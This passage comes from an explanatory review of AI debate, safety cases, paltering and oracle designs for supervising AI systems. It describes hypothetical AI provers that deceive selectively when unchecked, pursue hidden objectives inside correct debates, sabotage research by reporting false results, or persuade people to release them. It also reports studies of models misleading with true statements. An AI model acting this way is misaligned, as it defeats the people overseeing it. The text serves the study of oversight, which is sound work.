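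Model verifiers may be worse at withholding judgement. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied models that gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, although their instructions allowed them not to take a side. When these models had to list the evidence first, they usually listed evidence for both sides and still chose one side.

After Bowman's talk, an audience member asked what happens if both provers are confidently wrong because neither knows the right theory. Bowman replied that the human has to check everything, including whether the evidence comes from its stated source and whether the logic holds. A winning case would then often be close to a proof, and the debate could be very long and expensive. This answer deals with invented sources and bad logic, but a genuine paper can still be wrong, and two provers who believe it will not point out the error.

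Another questioner worried that training would teach provers to hide mistakes in the blind spots of human reasoning. Bowman expects careful verifiers to learn to avoid most fallacies after enough correction, and would use only a small, heavily trained group. Bowman concedes that "none of this works" if some blind spots can't be trained away.

### Safety cases

Engineers use safety cases to set out arguments that depend on many uncertain premises. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil require safety cases. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The table shows the notation's main elements, with an invented example about a pump that delivers a drug into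 a patient's vein.

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | rectangle | The pump will not deliver a fatal overdose |
| Context | rounded rectangle | Trained nurses use the pump in a hospital |
| Strategy | parallelogram | Deal with each known cause of an overdose separately |
| Assumption | oval marked "A" | The list of causes is complete |
| Solution (evidence) | circle | Results of 10,000 test infusions |

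The strategy splits the main goal into smaller ones, such as "the pump stops if its sensor fails", and each branch ends in evidence. A similar notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, uses the three elements in its name. Both notations show what supports each claim, but the text inside the boxes is ordinary language, and the diagram doesn't guarantee that meeting the smaller goals is enough to meet the larger one.

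Some researchers have therefore proposed writing safety cases in formal logic. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, separates doubts about the reasoning from doubts about our knowledge of the system and its surroundings. Software could in principle remove the first kind, so reviewers could concentrate on the second, which Rushby considers the main challenge. In the pump example, a logic checker would reject the argument unless it included the premise that the list of causes is complete, but only people who know about pumps could judge whether that premise is true.

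The evidence on fallacies suggests that formal logic would miss many of them. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined real safety cases and drew up a list of common fallacies, including ambiguous language, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. A formal checker can't detect that evidence is missing, and it accepts an unsupported assertion if the author labels it a premise. In a 2015 survey of proposals to formalise safety arguments, Patrick Graydon concluded that it was unclear whether formalisation would improve the arguments enough to be worth the cost, and called for experiments. He also warned that fewer people can read a formal argument. If the engineer who knows that a premise is false can't read the argument, formalising it could make the mistake more likely to go unnoticed.

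Developers of AI systems have begun to write safety cases as well. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one that relies on debate. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument that it won't do so rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
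3. The system will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The company uses it only where a few errors would not be disastrous.

The layout shows clearly how much depends on the second claim. Elasky and colleagues point out that the sketch needs debate to provide a reward signal that developers can trust, along with further assumptions about whether training converges, whether the system explores enough kinds of behaviour, and whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Their experiments test only whether debate helps a weaker verifier recognise wrong answers, in subjects where a program can check the result. Buhl and colleagues present the case as a sketch and list the research problems to solve before it could persuade anyone that a system is safe.

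### Experts who can't show their steps

All these rules assume that someone who knows the answer can break the reasons for it into pieces that a verifier can check. Barnes and Christiano doubt this. They distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning patterns in many examples. They think there are far more cases where experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident than cases where experts could write out an argument that makes a layperson equally confident. They expect this gap to affect many important decisions.

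Experts' knowledge may also be missing from the literature. Bowman helped create the GPQA science questions, which people trained in another field usually get wrong even with access to the internet. In one chemistry question, a substance is bright yellow. A specialist may know which compounds have that colour, but many papers on those compounds don't mention it. Khan and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI systems, which may have learned things in training that they can't easily cite.

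One reply is to accept that verifiers will stay unsure about some correct answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* expresses the hope that if an argument is too complex to follow, the verifier will remain uncertain rather than become confident in a wrong answer. This keeps false acceptances low only if verifiers know when they can't follow an argument, and the people in that study were overconfident when they felt surest. Leaving verifiers uncertain also means giving up some of the answers for which people most need an expert.

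Other kinds of evidence could recover part of the loss. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for debates about mathematics and experimental data for debates about physics. Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each conclusion through debate.

People often decide whether to trust human experts by looking at their record. A radiologist may be unable to explain why a shadow on a scan looks like cancer. But if biopsies confirmed 180 of the radiologist's last 200 diagnoses, a layperson can check that figure and use it as a premise. The argument also needs the premise that the new scan is similar to the earlier ones. An honest expert may be able to support this premise, but a deceptive prover could answer correctly whenever it expects someone to check and save its false answer for a case that nobody can check. There is also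 no record to consult for a decision that nobody has faced before.

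## How can an argument mislead when every step is correct?

A prover can mislead someone without using a false premise or a bad inference. In their 2019 physics debates, Barnes and colleagues often saw the dishonest prover break a problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were all true but led to the wrong answer. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest prover had to attack this breakdown than when it presented its own case. The team therefore had both provers set out their own arguments at the same time.

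A well-known riddle works in the same way. Three guests pay $10 each for a hotel room that costs $25. The porter brings back the $5 change, gives each guest $1 and keeps $2. Then someone points out that:

1. The guests have now paid $27.
2. The porter has $2.
3. $27 and $2 make $29.
4. The guests originally handed over $30.

All four claims are true, but they suggest that a dollar has disappeared. The mistake is to add the porter's $2 to the $27, which already includes it. An opponent who has to dispute one of the four claims will lose, however well they understand the problem.

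Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question, which they call the meta-debate, to every argument: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest prover can dispute that question instead of a single claim. In the riddle, it would explain that the $27 consists of $25 for the room and $2 for the porter.

The added question is much harder to settle when the claims are evidence. If premises logically imply a conclusion, adding another true premise doesn't change that, but new evidence can reverse a conclusion. In the stroke example, learning that the drug causes serious bleeding may reverse the decision to prescribe it, and learning that doctors can treat most of the bleeding may reverse it again. So whether the claims support the answer depends on what the prover left out, and no rule about individual steps can list everything that matters. A debate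 about the added question can have the same problem because it also consists of selected claims, and when the rounds run out, somebody still has to judge whether a few true statements give a fair picture.

### A correct verdict that serves another purpose

Holland and colleagues distinguish a prover's task objective, such as winning the debate, from a latent objective, which is any other effect it pursues through the exchange. Many transcripts usually lead to the same correct verdict, so the prover can choose one that also serves its latent objective.

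In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the prover can show this honestly. But if the prover also wants people to blame poor maintenance, it can choose evidence of damage that points to neglect. The reader correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an opinion about its maintenance, which nobody debated.

Holland and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in doubly-efficient debate, whose rules allow a prover's estimates to be slightly off. A prover can use this tolerance to pursue a hidden objective and still win about as often as an honest prover. The effect in each round can be tiny, but it adds up over a long debate. They measure how much the transcript reveals about the hidden question, whether or not it creates a false impression, so their result doesn't show that readers end up misled.

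They also propose a further check that lets the opponent object if the estimates lean in the same direction over many rounds, even when each one is acceptable by itself. A prover whose estimates lean by more than a certain threshold then wins at most one time in 150. An honest prover with a true claim wins at least three times in five, slightly less than the two in three that the original rules guarantee. The verifier has to examine four times as many rounds to catch a lean half as large, and smaller leans still pass. The check also needs a correct value to compare each estimate with, and no such value exists for how much of the evidence about a bridge should concern its maintenance.

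### How far accurate statements can shift beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is not allowed to lie. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

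When the model was free to lie, its arguments for a theory raised people's belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, so the rule favoured the truth. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it. In the rest, its arguments had about 64 per cent of their earlier effect.

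Despite the rule, the fact-checker rated 5.9 per cent of the model's claims false. But false claims can't easily explain the whole effect, because belief also rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. Costello and colleagues conclude that the "local" truth of each claim may be a poor guide to the "global" truth of the conclusion. They call using true statements to mislead "paltering".

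Provers that are allowed to lie rarely limit themselves to paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which people or models tried to persuade someone, and found only 51 with misleading statements but no false ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that models persuaded best when told to use facts and evidence, but that this instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. A ban on false statements therefore takes away something persuaders use. It also gives them a reason to palter more, and a ban on paltering would be hard to enforce. In the 2026 study, judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

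Verifiers are often models, and true statements can mislead them too. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models true social media posts about six news events, selected to suggest a false or unconfirmed rumour. Commercial models accepted the rumour 74.4 per cent of the time on average, and open models 70.6 per cent. The rates for individual models ranged from 42.4 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5 per cent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku, so current models may well do better. A second model, which reviewed the first models' reports and could see the original posts, still accepted the rumour more than half the time.

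Requiring the prover to mention every important fact would prevent some of this, but the prover could still choose their order and wording. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model set-ups three facts for a decision and three against it in each of 160 scenarios. The models summarised the facts once as neutral advisers and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts they included, but they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and describe the facts in ways that suited the goal, for instance by calling a cost "just $8,900". In the set-up with the largest change in order, a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one in about 17 more of every 100 pairs than in the neutral summaries. The study measured only the text, so the changes might not have affected anyone's decision.

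### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Someone analysing data has many more choices, such as which people to include and which other factors to adjust for. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data but opposite beliefs about questions such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one.

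AI agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, and agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find that it reduces support. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the 160 analyses, which covered four questions. Human experts also judged 40 of the analyses, and in 31 cases most of them agreed. The reviewers read the kind of summary a published paper would contain, so they could judge the reported analysis but not how the agent had chosen it from 100 analyses.

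Giving the reviewer the full record helps only partly. In Bertran, Fogliato and Wu's *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), an AI auditor read everything each agent had done, including its code, and rejected a third of nearly 5,000 analyses. It rejected more than half of those by agents told to look for confirming results, and 23 per cent of those by agents with neutral instructions. But instructions still affected the conclusions of the analyses that passed. Overall, agents encouraged to search hard for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Belief had a clearer effect in Miao and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because every agent there had to try so many models before choosing one.

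Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses and record all the results. If only 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02. The reported analysis may still be sound, but the reader knows it is unusual. When Miao and colleagues applied this method to an earlier study by human researchers, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5 per cent. The method still leaves some discretion to whoever decides which analyses count as reasonable.

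### Accepting only one answer

Another approach is to limit the prover's choices. For example, 91 can be written as 7 × 13 or 13 × 7, but a rule that factors must go from smallest to largest allows only the first.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) applies this idea to interactive proofs. When a problem has many correct solutions, the verifier accepts only one "canonical" solution, and a dishonest prover is unlikely to get another accepted. For example, two networks that differ only in how they are drawn may have many ways to match their points. The verifier accepts only the matching that comes first in a fixed order, much like alphabetical order. The prover has to show that this matching works and that no earlier one does.

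Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this for networks in a fixed number of rounds. They also show that a fixed number of rounds is unlikely to be enough for the hardest problems in NP, such as finding a large group of people who all know each other. It can be done if the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, but the prover may then need far more computing power. For some easier problems, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives methods that let the verifier check the canonical solution with much less work than it would take to find it.

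The user gives up the chance to get a better solution. For example, the first valid conference schedule in dictionary order might put the main speaker at seven in the morning. The rule also fixes only the solution, so the prover may still be able to choose between messages when proving that the solution is canonical. It is also unclear what the canonical argument for prescribing a drug would be.

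### A bare yes or no

A stricter proposal keeps people from seeing the argument at all. In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, Alice and Bob discuss how to get safe answers from an AI that may be hostile. Alice finally suggests that people choose a theorem in advance and have the AI try to prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. A program checks the proof and outputs only 1 or 0, and then thermite destroys the program. Nobody reads the proof, so the AI can't mislead people by how it frames things or what it chooses to mention.

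Bob agrees that this might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless". He wants AI to help protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, but researchers in his field rarely know which theorem they need. Most of their work is thinking of theorems, so he estimates that the machine would have put them only a week or a month ahead. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, but Bob objects that this would again give the AI a rich way to influence people.

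"Useless" is too strong for other purposes. An engineer who has already specified what a program must do knows which theorem to ask about. In mathematics, a 1 would settle a famous conjecture but give even less insight than Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because people can at least study the proof.

A commenter on Arbital points out that yes-or-no questions can also recover a full solution. The user asks whether any solution starts with 1, or with 0, then does the same for each following digit. If the user always chooses 1 where possible, this leads to a single canonical solution. But it works only if the AI always does its best to answer. A 0 from the checker means that the AI supplied no valid proof, which could be because the statement is false, the proof was too hard to find, or the AI withheld it.

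### Short answers without a proof

Most questions have no formal proof, but limiting a prover to short answers still gives it less room to persuade. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions but might use its answers to persuade people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle must choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. At the extreme, the list is only "yes" and "no".

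This design works poorly for questions where giving an answer can make it true. If the oracle names the company whose shares will rise most, investors may buy them and push up the price. Letting the oracle choose its own wording makes the problem worse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle rewarded for correct predictions may choose the phrasing most likely to make its prediction come true.

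Long answers are hard to build safely from short ones. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each, but the two messages might be harmful when combined, even if each is harmless alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into parts and check one part at a time, which excludes any question where half an answer is meaningless by itself.

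Their other design allows long answers but tries to remove the reward for manipulation. Occasionally, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing them. However, it predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction, so the prediction can be wrong once people read it. In one simulation, a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after the public saw a forecast of 6. The design also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can later check.

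A one-word answer gives the reader no reasons to examine, so without a proof they have to rely on the oracle's incentives or its record. The person asking also has to choose what to discuss, so someone who asks only whether the drug prevents strokes will get a truthful "yes" and hear nothing about the bleeding.
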